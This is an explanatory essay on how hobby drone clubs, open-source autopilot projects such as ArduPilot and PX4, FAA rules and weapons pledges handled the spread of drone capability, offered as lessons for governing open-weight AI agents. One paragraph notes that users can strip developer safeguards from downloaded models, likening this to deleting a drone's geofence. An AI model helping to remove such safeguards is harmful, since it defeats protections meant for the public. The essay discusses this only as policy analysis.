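# What hobby drone communities teach about governing open-weight AI agents

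## How hobbyists built drones outside companies and governments

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, steered by radio from the ground or by its own software. Until the mid-2000s drones came almost entirely from the aerospace industry, which built them for armed forces. From 2007 amateurs made their own from model aircraft, cheap circuit boards and software that they wrote together and published online. By October 2014 more than 100,000 people were using one family of that software, according to the Dronecode Foundation, a non-profit started that month for open-source drone projects.

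Clubs, manufacturers and governments have since tried many ways to keep these aircraft safe. Most apply to some part of the aircraft or to someone who supplies it, so it helps to understand the aircraft first.

### The parts of a drone and what the autopilot does

Most hobby drones are multicopters, which hover on several propellers, usually four. PX4's *Basic Concepts*, a beginner's guide from one of the large autopilot projects, puts their popularity down partly to how easily people can assemble them. The main parts are:

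- a frame, with an arm for each motor;
- electric motors, a battery, and electronic speed controllers that set how much power each motor gets;
- a flight controller, which is a small computer on a circuit board;
- sensors: a gyroscope for rotation, an accelerometer for acceleration and the direction of gravity, a magnetometer that works as a compass, a barometer for height, and usually a GPS receiver;
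- a radio receiver for the pilot's handheld transmitter, and often a second radio that exchanges data with a laptop or phone on the ground.

The flight controller runs firmware, which is software stored on a device to run its hardware. Hobbyists use "autopilot" to mean the firmware, the board it runs on, or both. An open-source autopilot is software that flies a drone, published for anyone to copy, change and install.

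A quadcopter has no wings to steady it and will tip over within moments if its motors fall out of balance. No human could adjust four motors quickly enough, so the autopilot does it in a loop that never stops during flight:

1. It estimates where the aircraft is and how far it is leaning. No single sensor is good enough for this. A gyroscope reacts at once, but its small errors pile up, while GPS does not drift but is coarse and slow. The software blends the readings.
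2. It compares the estimate with a target, such as "level" or "ten metres above this spot".
3. It changes the power to the motors so as to shrink the difference.

ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control* gives the details for one widely used autopilot. The software first turns the error in angle into a speed at which the aircraft should rotate:

desired rotation rate = k × (target angle − actual angle)

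Suppose the target is level flight, a gust has tipped the aircraft 5 degrees to the right, and k is 4. The aircraft should then roll left at 20 degrees per second. A second stage compares that rate with the rotation the gyroscope measures, and calculates a correction from the size of the error, how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. A last stage, known as motor mixing, converts the corrections for roll, pitch, turning and climb into a power setting for each motor. A Pixhawk, a common type of flight controller, repeats all these steps 400 times a second.

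In manual flight, the pilot sets the target with the sticks. In autonomous flight, the target comes from a stored list of positions, and an additional control loop converts the remaining distance into a lean angle. The motors respond the same way in both cases. According to the PX4 guide, an aircraft running PX4 doesn't need a manual control system to fly an autonomous mission. The difference between a model aircraft and one that can fly a route alone is therefore mostly software, which costs nothing to copy.

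### How ArduPilot began

In early 2007 Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, took home a Lego robotics kit and a radio-controlled plane to interest his children in science. The robot bored them, and the plane hit a tree. In *Pioneering open source drones and robocars*, a Changelog podcast interview, Anderson recalled looking up what a flying robot would need and finding that the Lego kit already had most of it. The family built a Lego autopilot at the dining table, and a nine-year-old wrote the program. It flew, though not well. That May Anderson opened a website, DIY Drones, partly to record his experiments and partly to "ask dumb questions in public".

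One of the people who turned up was Jordi Muñoz, a 20-year-old from Tijuana who was living near Los Angeles. He was waiting for a US residence permit and could not legally work or enrol at a college until it came. The BBC's *The Mexican immigrant who set up a global drone firm* describes how he made an autopilot from the motion sensors in a games-console controller, using a domestic oven to fix the chips to the circuit board. He posted his progress on the site, and Anderson sent him a cheque for $500 without meeting him. In 2009 the two founded 3D Robotics to sell boards and kits.

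Jason Short was ArduPilot's third creator. Make:'s *Making Drones in Tijuana* (2012) describes him as an industrial designer by day and a drone programmer by night. He rewrote the ArduPilot code from scratch between November 2009 and February 2010, according to ArduPilot's timeline, and added functions such as circling a point and flying back to the launch site. In April 2011 he flew the first fully autonomous mission of the multicopter version. In June 2025, just after Ukrainian drones running ArduPilot had struck Russian bombers, Anderson still named the three of them as its creators in a post that Rudra quotes in *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*.

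The timeline credits more than a dozen other people by name for writing the code. By February 2012, Andrew Tridgell had taken over the plane version and Short had handed the multicopter version to Randy Mackay, so the project could continue without its founders.

### Why the ability spread

Drone parts had become cheap mainly because smartphone makers were buying motion sensors, GPS chips, processors, cameras, wireless modules and batteries in enormous numbers. The Linux Foundation's *Dronecode Taking the Internet of Things to the Skies* takes this list of parts from a talk by Anderson. Lorenz Meier, who later started PX4, writes in *The Sky's the Limit for Open-source Drone Tech* that drone sensors were expensive in 2007 and that phones then made them affordable.

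Prices for the ArduPilot board show how far the cost of entry fell. Mellis (2008), in *ArduPilot and other Arduino-based DIY Drones projects*, reported that the project billed its $110 system as the world's cheapest autopilot. DIY Drones said an earlier version on a different processor had cost $300. In early 2009 the electronics shop SparkFun began selling a board for $24.95, and the first batch sold out in seven minutes, according to Torrone, in *ArduPilot*. The $110 price had included a $60 GPS module and the new price did not, so the comparable drop was from $110 to about $85. The board also handled only navigation, and most planes needed a separate $70 stabilising unit, which brought the whole autopilot to about $155. A complete drone, including the model plane, still cost less than $500.

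Hobbyists needed help making cheap parts work together, and for this the DIY Drones website mattered more than the shop. Building a drone takes some knowledge of electronics, programming and aerodynamics, and hardly anyone joined with all three. Members answered one another's questions, then began to improve one another's code and circuit designs, and eventually formed teams. By 2012, the site had 30,000 registered members and 80,000 comments a year, according to VentureBeat's report on Anderson's talk at the Defcon hacker conference that year. Two years later it had nearly 60,000 active members. Muñoz told the BBC that he could not have sold as much if he had developed the product alone. But publishing the software also let any rival use it, and several Chinese firms did.

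Next, people who wanted a drone but didn't want to solder or compile anything asked for kits, which 3D Robotics supplied. Later customers wanted an aircraft that flew out of the box. Each new group was larger and less skilled than the last, and could still find the earlier groups' code and advice online.

Anderson says gaps in the law allowed this. US export rules treated an autopilot as a possible controller for a cruise missile, and putting a design on the internet counted as exporting it. But the rules exempted material in the public domain, and he says that open-source publication qualified. Inspectors and the FBI still visited, and he dates the end of the restriction on autopilots of that quality to 2013, when shops were selling similar ones. In a Stanford talk, *The Ups and Downs of a Drone Startup*, Anderson (2018) listed other gaps. Flights below 400 feet, in daylight, within the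 pilot's sight and away from people needed no permission, and boards sold to developers did not need the radio approval required for consumer products. He tells these stories years later to amuse an audience, and the legal details are probably less exact than he makes them sound. Still, it is believable that rules written for companies and their products did not cover volunteers posting code.

Amateurs could also learn from crashes, because nobody was on board and little money was at stake. They could release a flawed version, see what broke and fix it, which an airliner manufacturer could never do. Anderson estimates that the early aircraft crashed on nearly every flight, then about once in ten flights by 2010, and about once in a hundred when the company judged them ready for consumers.

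### PX4, Betaflight and the habit of copying

PX4 soon followed ArduPilot. It grew out of a student project at ETH Zurich, where Meier and a team of 14 students built their own drone because they could not buy one able to carry a computer for machine vision. Meier started the software in 2011. It now runs on aircraft ranging from racing quadcopters to industrial survey drones, and its licence lets companies use and modify the code in their own products. The Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware*, a directory of such projects, counts 9,901 contributors to PX4 and 6,455 to Betaflight.

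Betaflight serves different users, who mostly fly "first-person view", watching live video from a camera on the aircraft while they race or perform stunts. They care more about precise handling than automatic missions. The project began as a fork, a copy of a software project that its new owners develop independently. They don't have to ask the original developers, because an open-source licence already gives everyone permission. According to Betaflight, programmers moved a program called MultiWii to faster chips and named the result Baseflight. A disagreement in that project led to a fork named Cleanflight, and in 2015 people who wanted to try newer features forked Cleanflight to create Betaflight, which is now the more popular of the two.

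A group called MegaPirates produced the first successful fork of ArduPilot in December 2010. The ArduPilot project says its software is now used in over 1,000,000 vehicles, with hobbyists as the largest group of users. This figure can only be an estimate because nobody has to report making a copy.

### Three routes to a drone

A point of control is a person, firm or step through which someone can apply a rule, such as a shop, a server or the maintainer of a piece of software. A pilot passes through more or fewer of these before flying, depending on how they got the drone.

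Most people buy a finished drone, typically from DJI, a company in Shenzhen. DJI took the consumer market from 3D Robotics and other American rivals with better products and lower prices. Anderson recalls the price of a consumer drone falling from $1,300 to $500 in nine months. DJI writes the firmware, sells the aircraft and supplies the updates, so it can put a geofence into every aircraft it ships. A geofence is a boundary stored in software that makes a drone warn its pilot, stop, land or turn back, depending on its position.

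With a kit that runs open-source code, several parties share that power. One company may sell the board and another the frame, while a group of volunteers and paid developers decides what goes into the official firmware. Dozens of boards from many makers run ArduPilot, so pressure on one seller achieves little. When 3D Robotics stopped funding ArduPilot's developers in March 2016, the developers set up a non-profit the same month and kept working. The owner also controls the settings. PX4 includes a geofence, but the owner draws the boundary and chooses what happens when the aircraft crosses it. The beginners' guide names the parameter that turns a safety switch on or off.

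Official maintainers also have no control over someone who builds a drone at home and installs a fork of the flight software, because the fork's author can add features the maintainers rejected and delete safeguards they required. The remaining points of control are the trade in motors, batteries and chips, many of which have other uses, and whatever the authorities can do where the drone flies.

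People can move between buying finished drones and building their own. VentureBeat described 3D Robotics hardware that made the Parrot AR Drone, a finished consumer quadcopter, fly autonomously. 3D Robotics' own 2015 Solo was a finished drone that ran ArduPilot. A restriction on finished drones will therefore hold back only people who lack the skill, money or patience to build one, though that may be most people.

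### Capability diffusion, careless use and deliberate misuse

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the few who first had it to many people whom no institution supervises. Anderson saw early on that he was part of such a process. In a post that Boing Boing (2009) reprinted, he called it "sobering" that amateurs now had access to a technology that only the military had a few years before. He made a bolder claim at Defcon, where he said his company's drones had 90 percent of the performance of military drones for 1 percent of the price. He didn't say how he measured performance, and a foam plane with a circuit board does not do 90 percent of what a Predator does. The comparison is more reasonable for the narrower task of flying a camera to a chosen point and back.

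When many people have an ability, some of them will do harm with it, either carelessly or deliberately. Careless use is harm by people who would obey a rule if they knew it or were reminded of it, such as a beginner who films a sunset from a park without realising that the park is under the approach to a runway. Deliberate misuse is harm by people who set out to break the rule, such as a smuggler who flies drugs into a prison. An on-screen warning may be enough to stop the beginner, but the smuggler will ignore it or install firmware that never shows it. Anyone who claims that a control works therefore has to specify which of these groups it works on.

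Policymakers now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. People can download the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run or alter the model on their own machines. An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions with tools over many steps, such as running code or using websites. A person who connects a downloaded model to such software has an agent that works without the developer's servers. They can also try to remove any safeguards the developer built in, much as someone who forks a drone's code can delete its geofence. The two cases are worth comparing because people can copy, alter and use both technologies without asking the maker.

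## Safety rules made by flying clubs and online forums

Model-aircraft clubs had rules against careless flying long before amateurs began building drones. The main body behind those rules in the United States is the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), founded in 1936. The *AMA Member Safety Handbook* (2023) reports more than 180,000 members and describes a safety programme that works through "education and voluntary compliance".

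### How a club gets its members to follow the rules

The AMA's one-page *National Model Aircraft Safety Code* (2018) is a pledge that opens with "As an AMA member I agree" and lists ten promises. Members promise not to fly carelessly or after drinking, to give way to any aircraft with people on board, and to keep the model in sight. They also agree to avoid flying over bystanders, moving vehicles and occupied buildings. Except during take-off and landing, they must keep a powered model at least 25 feet from everyone but themselves and their helpers. Pilots who use an autopilot must follow extra rules.

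Several of these promises are much easier to keep at a club field than in a park. One is to fly behind an established safety line that separates the aircraft from spectators. A club can mark this line once and leave it in place.

Membership also gave hobbyists benefits they could lose, such as the use of a flying field, since a large model aircraft needs a lot of open space. The AMA (2025) still advertises access to thousands of club sites as a reason to join.

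Insurance gave members another reason to follow the safety code. Under the AMA's *2017 Insurance Summary*, a member who injured someone or damaged their property was covered for up to $2.5 million per accident if the flying followed the code. This condition is older than hobby drones. Model Aviation's *Revised Insurance Summary* (1991) applied it to a policy that paid up to $500,000. Clubs are also covered, including for accidents other than crashes. The AMA's example is a badly secured loudspeaker that falls on a spectator's car.

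Members also got teachers. Flying a radio-controlled helicopter used to take hours of practice, and a beginner without help would probably wreck the aircraft. The insurance excluded business activities, except for lessons that members sold to other members. A beginner taught by an older member could learn the club's rules while learning to fly.

The pressure on a careless member works roughly like this:

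1. The member wants to keep using the field, and the club decides who may use it.
2. The club needs the landowner's goodwill and its AMA charter. A serious accident could threaten both, so other members have a reason to object when someone flies over the car park.
3. Someone who ignores them risks losing the field. If an accident happens outside the code, that person may also have to pay the claim.
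4. Following the rules costs very little by comparison, so most people follow them.

This account rests more on incentives than on disciplinary records, because there seems to be no public count of how often clubs ground or expel people. The threat of losing insurance was weaker than it looks. AMA cover pays only after other policies, such as homeowner's insurance, so some members had other cover. The code also forbids careless flying, but many accidents that lead to claims involve some carelessness, so an insurer that strictly required compliance with the code would refuse many of the claims that members buy cover for. The shared field and the other people on it probably did more than the insurance threat to make members follow the rules.

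### Buyers who never joined

Ready-to-fly drones removed most of the reasons to join a club. SparkFun's *Enginursday*, a column by the electronics shop that sold early ArduPilot boards, describes a market of self-stabilizing aircraft, from $50 toys to $1,000 models with live video. Their owners did not need a club to teach them to fly, and they did not need its field because a small quadcopter can take off from a back garden. Few would have thought about liability insurance for a drone bought ready to fly from an electronics shop.

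Membership figures suggest that most of these buyers did not join the AMA. A presentation to the Alaska Legislature (2016) put the AMA's membership at 175,000, so it grew by only about 5,000 in the next seven years. Over 1.66 million people registered as recreational drone owners between December 2015 and the end of 2025, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. The comparison is rough, because some buyers will have joined as older members left, and many registered owners have since given up the hobby. But if even a tenth of those who registered had joined and stayed, the AMA would have nearly doubled in size.

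Model aircraft makers did try to reach customers directly. The manual for one model aeroplane reprints an older *AMA Safety Code*, which includes a promise not to fly above about 400 feet within three miles of an airport without telling the airport operator. A warning at the top makes AMA liability protection conditional on following the code, which is no threat to someone who has never joined the AMA.

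Hobbyists point to their long safety record. In an earlier handbook, the AMA wrote that Congress "officially recognized the efficacy" of community-based safety programmes in 2012 and again in 2016. The FAA's approach gives the hobbyists' claim some support. For more than thirty years the agency only advised them, which it would probably not have done if model planes had been hitting airliners. But a vote in Congress doesn't measure safety, and the AMA lobbies in Washington for its members. Measuring safety would require accident rates for club members and for other flyers, which nobody appears to have published. Even those rates would be hard to interpret, because careful people may be more likely to join a club. Older models were also difficult to fly, which kept many careless people out of the hobby.

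Critics reply that whatever the clubs did for their members, their norms never reached the new buyers, and the membership figures support this. Both sides could be right, since withholding benefits doesn't influence people who never wanted them.

### What forum moderators could do

Many people who built their own drones joined an online forum. The rules of DIY Drones, the community that ArduPilot grew out of, covered many of the same points as the AMA code. Members had to fly for recreation, below 400 feet and within sight, with a way to take manual control if the autopilot failed. The site also banned talk of military or weaponised drones.

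Moderators had several ways to enforce the rules:

- They could edit or delete posts that they thought unsafe. The rules call this a judgement, because a public discussion of why something is dangerous can be useful.
- They did not tolerate discussion of illegal or harmful uses. Members had to follow US law or, if they lived elsewhere, the law of their own country.
- They promised to report any discussion that looked illegal or harmful to the authorities. The site had also encouraged regulators, defence agencies and police to become members, and many did.
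- They warned people who were hostile to others, and suspended those who carried on. The rules do not set out the same steps for dangerous flying.

All of these rules apply to what people write. Moderators could see only posts, so they couldn't act against a member who flew recklessly and kept quiet about it. For long-distance flights and flights over cities, the rules say the site will assume that the pilot has FAA clearance "or we don't want to know about it". That kept bad examples off the front page, but it also gave members a reason to leave out the details.

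Forums had less to withhold than clubs did. A suspended member could no longer ask questions, which would matter to someone halfway through building an aircraft. But the posts were public, and the site's licence let anyone reuse them with credit, so a suspended member could still read the advice and copy the designs. Administrators also had little to give the police beyond what was already public, since they could see only a member's username and email address, and the hosting company held the server logs.

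A forum could at least warn newcomers. In *Read this before you fly your drone*, WoodiE, an administrator of the radio-controlled model forum RCTalk, tells people with their first multicopter not to go downtown to film a college football game or a burning building. This is good advice against careless use, but it only reaches buyers who look at a hobby forum before their first flight.

### How US law came to rely on the clubs

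The FAA first published voluntary safety suggestions for model aircraft in 1981. In 2007 it announced compulsory rules for commercial drones but left hobbyists with the voluntary ones. Kavanaugh (2017) set out this history in the federal appeals court ruling *John A. Taylor v. Michael P. Huerta*.

Congress turned the custom into law in 2012. Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act barred the FAA from making any rule about a model aircraft that met five conditions. One condition required the pilot to follow a community's safety guidelines and fly "within the programming of a nationwide community-based organization", a description that fitted the AMA well. The FAA could still act against anyone who endangered other aircraft.

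As drones became popular, the number of safety incidents rose, and in December 2015 the FAA ordered hobbyists to register. Owners had to give their name and addresses, pay $5 and put an identifying number on each aircraft. Those who didn't register faced up to three years in prison. John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule without a lawyer and won in May 2017. Judge Kavanaugh wrote that the case was simple because Congress had barred the FAA from making rules about model aircraft. He accepted that registration might well improve safety to some degree, but said that changing the law was up to Congress. Congress restored the requirement that December.

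Taylor sued again, this time over Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rules for small drones, and lost. The second ruling, by Garland (2018) in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, made clear that a hobby flight missing any of the exemption's five conditions fell under Part 107, which requires a pilot certificate. Someone who flew a new drone in the park without having heard of any flying organisation was probably not exempt and probably didn't know it. Congress had written the exemption with club flyers in mind, but the FAA was mostly worried about people outside the clubs.

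### Following a club's rules without joining

In October 2018 Congress replaced section 336 with a longer list of conditions. The U.S. Code's *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft* contains the current version, which Congress amended in 2024. A hobbyist who meets all the conditions can fly without a pilot certificate.

| Subject | 2012 exemption | Current law |
|---|---|---|
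| Purpose | Hobby or recreation | Recreation, which includes school and university use |
| Guidelines | Follow a community's guidelines and fly within a national organisation's programme | Follow guidelines that an organisation developed with the FAA, or fly within its programme |
| Sight | Pilot keeps the aircraft in view | Pilot, or an observer beside the pilot, keeps it in view |
| Other aircraft | Give way | Give way |
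| Airports | Notify the airport and its control tower before flying within 5 miles | Get authorisation before flying in controlled airspace |
| Height | No fixed limit | Usually 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace |
| Safety test | None | Pass it and keep proof |
| Registration | Not among the conditions | Register and mark the aircraft |

The change to the wording on guidelines matters because in 2012 a hobbyist had to follow a set of guidelines *and* fly within an organisation's programme, whereas now either is enough. The FAA's *Exception for Limited Recreational Operations of Unmanned Aircraft* (2025), a guidance document, confirms that flyers don't have to join the organisation whose guidelines they use. They should be able to tell an inspector or police officer which guidelines they follow, and they may only do the kinds of flying that those guidelines cover. If the guidelines don't cover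 night flying, for example, the pilot cannot fly at night under the exception.

The FAA recognises four organisations for this purpose: the AMA, the First Person View Freedom Coalition, the Flite Test Community Association and STEM+C Inc. To qualify, an organisation must be a non-profit with members, exist to further model aviation, publish comprehensive safety guidelines, and support local clubs and flying sites. The FAA can withdraw recognition if an organisation changes its guidelines without consulting the agency and does not fix the problem.

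The FAA therefore has much the same power over these organisations as a club has over its members. An organisation that loses FAA recognition can no longer apply for fixed flying sites, permission to sponsor events, or areas where drones may fly without Remote ID, the radio broadcast that identifies a drone and locates its pilot.

The law now applies club-style guidelines to every hobbyist who uses the exception, but flyers outside clubs don't have a club's field, insurance or older members. A non-member who breaks the guidelines loses nothing unless an official notices. If one does, the flight falls outside the exception, and the ordinary aviation rules and penalties apply. Those penalties are heavier than losing a place at the flying field but much less likely, because FAA inspectors, unlike fellow club members, usually aren't watching.

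### The TRUST test

The safety test is the part of the 2018 law most clearly aimed at people who bought a drone and never joined a club or forum. It is called The Recreational UAS (unmanned aircraft system) Safety Test, or TRUST, and has been available online since June 2021. According to the FAA's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)*, the agency writes the content and approved organisations give the test for free. These organisations include the AMA, the Boy Scouts and several colleges.

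The safety test for recreational drone flyers is closer to a short lesson than an exam. It usually takes 30 minutes or less, according to *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)*, a guide for hobbyists from Know Before You Fly. People can correct wrong answers until they reach 100 percent, so anyone who keeps going will pass. They then download a certificate, which they must show to the police or the FAA on request. The organisation that gave the test keeps no copy, and anyone who loses the certificate has to take the test again.

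The total number of completions of the safety test rose from 646,000 in December 2023 to 957,890 a year later, according to the FAA. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 1,226,168 completions by November 2025 and 371,334 recreational registrations, or fewer than one for every three certificates. The gap has several causes besides any unregistered flying. Certificates never expire, whereas registrations do, and some people will have taken the test twice after losing the first certificate. Drones of 250 grams or less need no registration for recreational flying, though their pilots still have to take the test.

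Nobody knows whether the test has changed how people fly. No published study appears to have compared people who took it with people who did not, or flying before 2021 with flying afterwards. Such a study would be difficult without central records, because a researcher who detects a drone above the height limit cannot look up whether its pilot passed.

DroneXL, a drone news site, reports that 58 percent of the flights that sensors detected in 2025 in airspace with mapped height limits exceeded those limits. That figure mixes hobbyists with professionals, who take a different test, so it is weak evidence for or against TRUST. Half an hour of instruction probably reduces careless use, though not among people who buy a drone without learning that there is a test.

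## Open-source autopilot projects and their rules against weapons

Flying clubs wrote their rules mainly to prevent accidents. People who write open-source autopilots also worry that someone will use their software to kill on purpose. The two largest projects, ArduPilot and PX4, have responded in nearly opposite ways. ArduPilot's developers have had a rule against helping with weapons since January 2018. PX4 appears to have no such rule, and its creator now runs a company that equips strike drones.

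### What ArduPilot's developers promise

ArduPilot (2018) adapted its developer code of conduct from the Contributor Covenant, a template that many open-source projects use to deal with harassment and insults. Much of the text covers the same subjects. The developers added several promises about weapons:

- They will try to find out what a piece of work is for if there is reason to think the vehicle may become a weapon.
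- They will not knowingly support or facilitate the weaponisation of systems that use ArduPilot.
- They will not modify the code with the intention of supporting weapons.
- They will not knowingly design, test or use an armed vehicle that runs ArduPilot.

They also promise not to knowingly assist projects in which ArduPilot would control human lives, such as crewed aircraft.

Most of ArduPilot's code of conduct applies only in the project's own spaces or when someone represents the project, for example by writing from an official email address, but the weapons rule applies all the time. Someone who works on ArduPilot in the evenings can't take a day job arming drones that run it, even if they never mention the project at work.

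The word "knowingly" leaves a large gap. Suppose a developer improves how the autopilot copes with losing GPS. This helps both a surveyor flying in a canyon and a soldier whose enemy is jamming GPS. The developer has kept the promise, because the change has an ordinary civilian purpose and the soldier never has to tell anyone about the military one. Asking about intent only helps with requests that already look suspicious.

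### What maintainers can and cannot stop

Maintainers are the developers who decide what goes into the official software, and they enforce the code of conduct. Anyone can report a breach by email. The team promises to investigate and to keep the name of the person who complained confidential. Maintainers can:

- reject or remove code, comments, bug reports and edits to the documentation;
- refuse to help with a project;
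- ban a contributor temporarily or permanently;
- discipline a fellow maintainer who doesn't enforce the code in good faith.

These powers matter to anyone who wants something from the project. A company that sells drones running ArduPilot would like its changes in the official version, because the volunteers then test and maintain them. If the maintainers reject the changes, the company has to keep its own fork and merge each new release into it. This work burdens a small firm, but an army can pay a few programmers to do it.

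Maintainers cannot stop anyone from downloading the software, forking it or adding a bomb release to their own copy. They don't know who most users are, and they can't switch off a copy because the autopilot flies without contacting their servers. There seems to be no public list of people they have banned for working on weapons, so it is hard to tell how often they have used the powers they do have.

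The rule has spread a little in the same way as the software, by copying. The code of conduct for the ArduPilot Methodic Configurator, a related tool, contains the same prohibitions, with the tool's name in place of ArduPilot's.

### Why the licence permits any use

The code of conduct binds people who join the development team. Other users only have to follow the software licence, which has no rule about weapons. ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)* says that businesses and individuals may use all the project's code "without any authorization or involvement from our team".

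GPLv3, the third version of the Free Software Foundation's GNU General Public License, mainly sets conditions on sharing software. A company that sells a drone running ArduPilot must tell customers that the software is open source and give them the source code, including its own changes. If the drone is a consumer product, the company must also let owners replace the software. ArduPilot's developers chose this licence because they thought companies would otherwise keep improvements to themselves, leading to many incompatible forks. But the duty to share begins only when someone passes the software on, so a security service that modifies ArduPilot for its own drones doesn't have to publish anything.

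The maintainers could not simply add a clause about weapons. GPLv3 bars people who pass on the software from adding restrictions on its use, and it lets recipients remove any added restrictions. To change the licence, the project would have to get consent from everyone who owns part of the code or rewrite their parts, and hundreds of people have contributed. Even then, older versions would remain available on the old terms.

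Some programmers think licences should forbid harmful uses. Coraline Ada Ehmke, who created the Contributor Covenant, published the Hippocratic License in 2019, which requires users to respect human rights. Supporters argue that people who give their work away should have some say in whether others use it to do harm, particularly where the law is slow or the government is doing the harm. Such a clause could have some effect on companies, since their lawyers tend to check licences before a product goes on sale.

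The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use. Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, takes the same view in an interview for *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025). She said that the open-source community, through its licences, makes no judgement about who uses software or why, and leaves that to lawmakers. She compared restricting use because of a drone attack to banning knives after a stabbing, and credited the freedom to use code for any purpose with much of open source's success over the past decade.

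The comparison with knives is weaker than it sounds, since many countries restrict who can buy knives and where people can carry them. Her point about lawmakers is more convincing, at least for war. A copyright holder enforces a licence by suing for breach of copyright, and an army is unlikely to ground its drones over a lawsuit, so a weapons clause would mostly restrain companies in countries with working courts.

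### How developers answer questions about military use

In a thread on ArduPilot's forum, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user wrote that pictures of military drones using the project's tools appeared every day, and asked whether the developers knew. A member of the development team replied that they did, and called it regrettable. The team had voted some years earlier to keep the project out of weapons, but could do little more than refuse to support or advertise them. The developer also said that the line was hard to draw, because ArduPilot fully supports search-and-rescue equipment. Some of that equipment, such as thermal cameras, can also be used to find soldiers.

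Another member felt uneasy about the feature that lets an aircraft drop a bag of flour or a piece of fruit on a target. The same calculation of when to let go would work for a bomb. The member had become "a bit selective" about whom to help.

Another user asked how well ArduPilot withstands electronic warfare, such as jamming, and whether anyone was testing it in Ukraine. One reply warned that the code of conduct made the subject divisive. It then gave a basic but useful answer, explaining that the firmware is only as vulnerable as the parts it runs on and that good shielding should make it robust. A later reply said that the project takes no part in any war and won't discuss military matters.

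The code and documentation are public, so developers who refuse to assist with weapons withhold only their help with particular problems. An organisation with its own engineers can manage without that help. The refusal probably hinders small groups of amateurs more, and these may include members of armed groups.

### PX4 and the companies that took defence work

PX4 uses the BSD 3-Clause licence, which is more permissive than GPLv3. A company can change the code and sell the result without publishing its changes, as long as it includes the copyright notice and the licence text. PX4 lists defence among the uses of its software, alongside commerce and research. In a forum thread, *Questions About PX4 Use in Regulated or Government Applications*, a newcomer asked whether the project had any official guidance on defence work. The thread closed automatically with no reply.

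Part of the difference may come from who has power in each project. ArduPilot left the Dronecode Foundation, which hosts PX4, in 2016. ArduPilot said it would not hand over its domains, trademarks and development accounts because this would give control to the foundation's "Platinum" corporate members. The dispute was not about weapons, but leaving meant that ArduPilot's developers could later vote for a weapons rule without asking corporate sponsors.

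Lorenz Meier, who started PX4, is now chief executive of Auterion, a defence software company. In July 2025, Auterion (2025) announced that it would deliver 33,000 "strike kits" to Ukraine under a $50 million Pentagon contract, about $1,500 each. It had already shipped thousands. In April 2026, Auterion (2026) announced a German contract under which its joint venture with Airlogix would build thousands of AI-guided strike drones for Ukraine. Resilience Media, a trade publication, has since reported an order that Meier called the company's largest partnership to date.

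The Dronecode Foundation has also moved toward military work. Drones and ground stations exchange messages in a format called MAVLink, which Meier also created. In May 2026, the foundation formed a group to develop a military extension. Its *MAVLink-M Work Group Announcement* (2026) argues that vendors were already adding private extensions for government programmes, and that without a shared standard these would split into incompatible forks. *Kicking off the new MAVLink Military Working Group in Washington, D.C.* says the early plans cover targeting, engagement and the safe arming of payloads. *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026) reports that by the end of July, engineers from 14 companies had completed seven working integrations at Auterion's factory in Virginia.

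If companies are going to arm drones anyway, openly developing a shared, tested way to do it may prevent some accidents. But publishing it also makes it available to people whom none of these companies would accept as customers. ArduPilot uses MAVLink too. Its developers can leave the military extension out of the official software, but anyone can add it to a fork, and the published specification will save them much of the work.

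### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, six robotics companies published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. They were worried that people had shown off home-made armed robots in public, and that this could damage trust in their products. Axios printed the full text in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022).

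The companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software for them, and not to support anyone else who did. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look into technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponisation. They added that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

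A company that sells robots can refuse a sale, which ArduPilot's volunteers cannot do. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* contains a similar policy for drone parts. Open Robotics is in much the same position as ArduPilot because it publishes free software, including the widely used Robot Operating System. In *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), the company admitted that its permissive licences made it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit the use of its software in weapons. It could only withhold its own expertise and labour.

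Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed the letter but noted in *Robotics industry takes a stand* that the signatories could still work with armed forces on other kinds of robot. Hyundai, which owned Boston Dynamics, had another subsidiary that was developing a walking military robot with weapons.

Two years after the pledge, Chinese state television showed Unitree's four-legged B1 robots carrying assault rifles in an exercise with Cambodian troops, according to War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign-policy publication. In August 2026, Martina of Reuters also described an armed Unitree robot accompanying Chinese soldiers. The footage does not show that Unitree fitted the rifles or knew about them, since anyone who buys a robot can arm it or resell it. Unitree may therefore have kept its promise, but the letter set up no outside body to investigate.

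### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian air bases with small quadcopters. Its agents had hidden the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks. Russian drivers, apparently unaware of the cargo, drove the trucks to locations near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Ukrainian officials said the attack used 117 drones, each with its own pilot.

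404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones ran ArduPilot. The pilots probably steered over Russian mobile-phone networks, which are slower and less reliable than an ordinary radio link. An autopilot helps by keeping the aircraft stable while the pilot waits for the delayed video.

Estimates of the number of aircraft hit vary by a factor of two. Meduza's *Ukraine's Spiderweb operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft* (2025) gave figures from Ukraine and a NATO official. Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reported a much lower American estimate. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* drew on analysts who studied satellite images and drone footage.

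| Who made the estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU and President Zelensky | 41 | About half of those hit |
| Senior NATO official | 40 | At least 10 to 13 |
| Two US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
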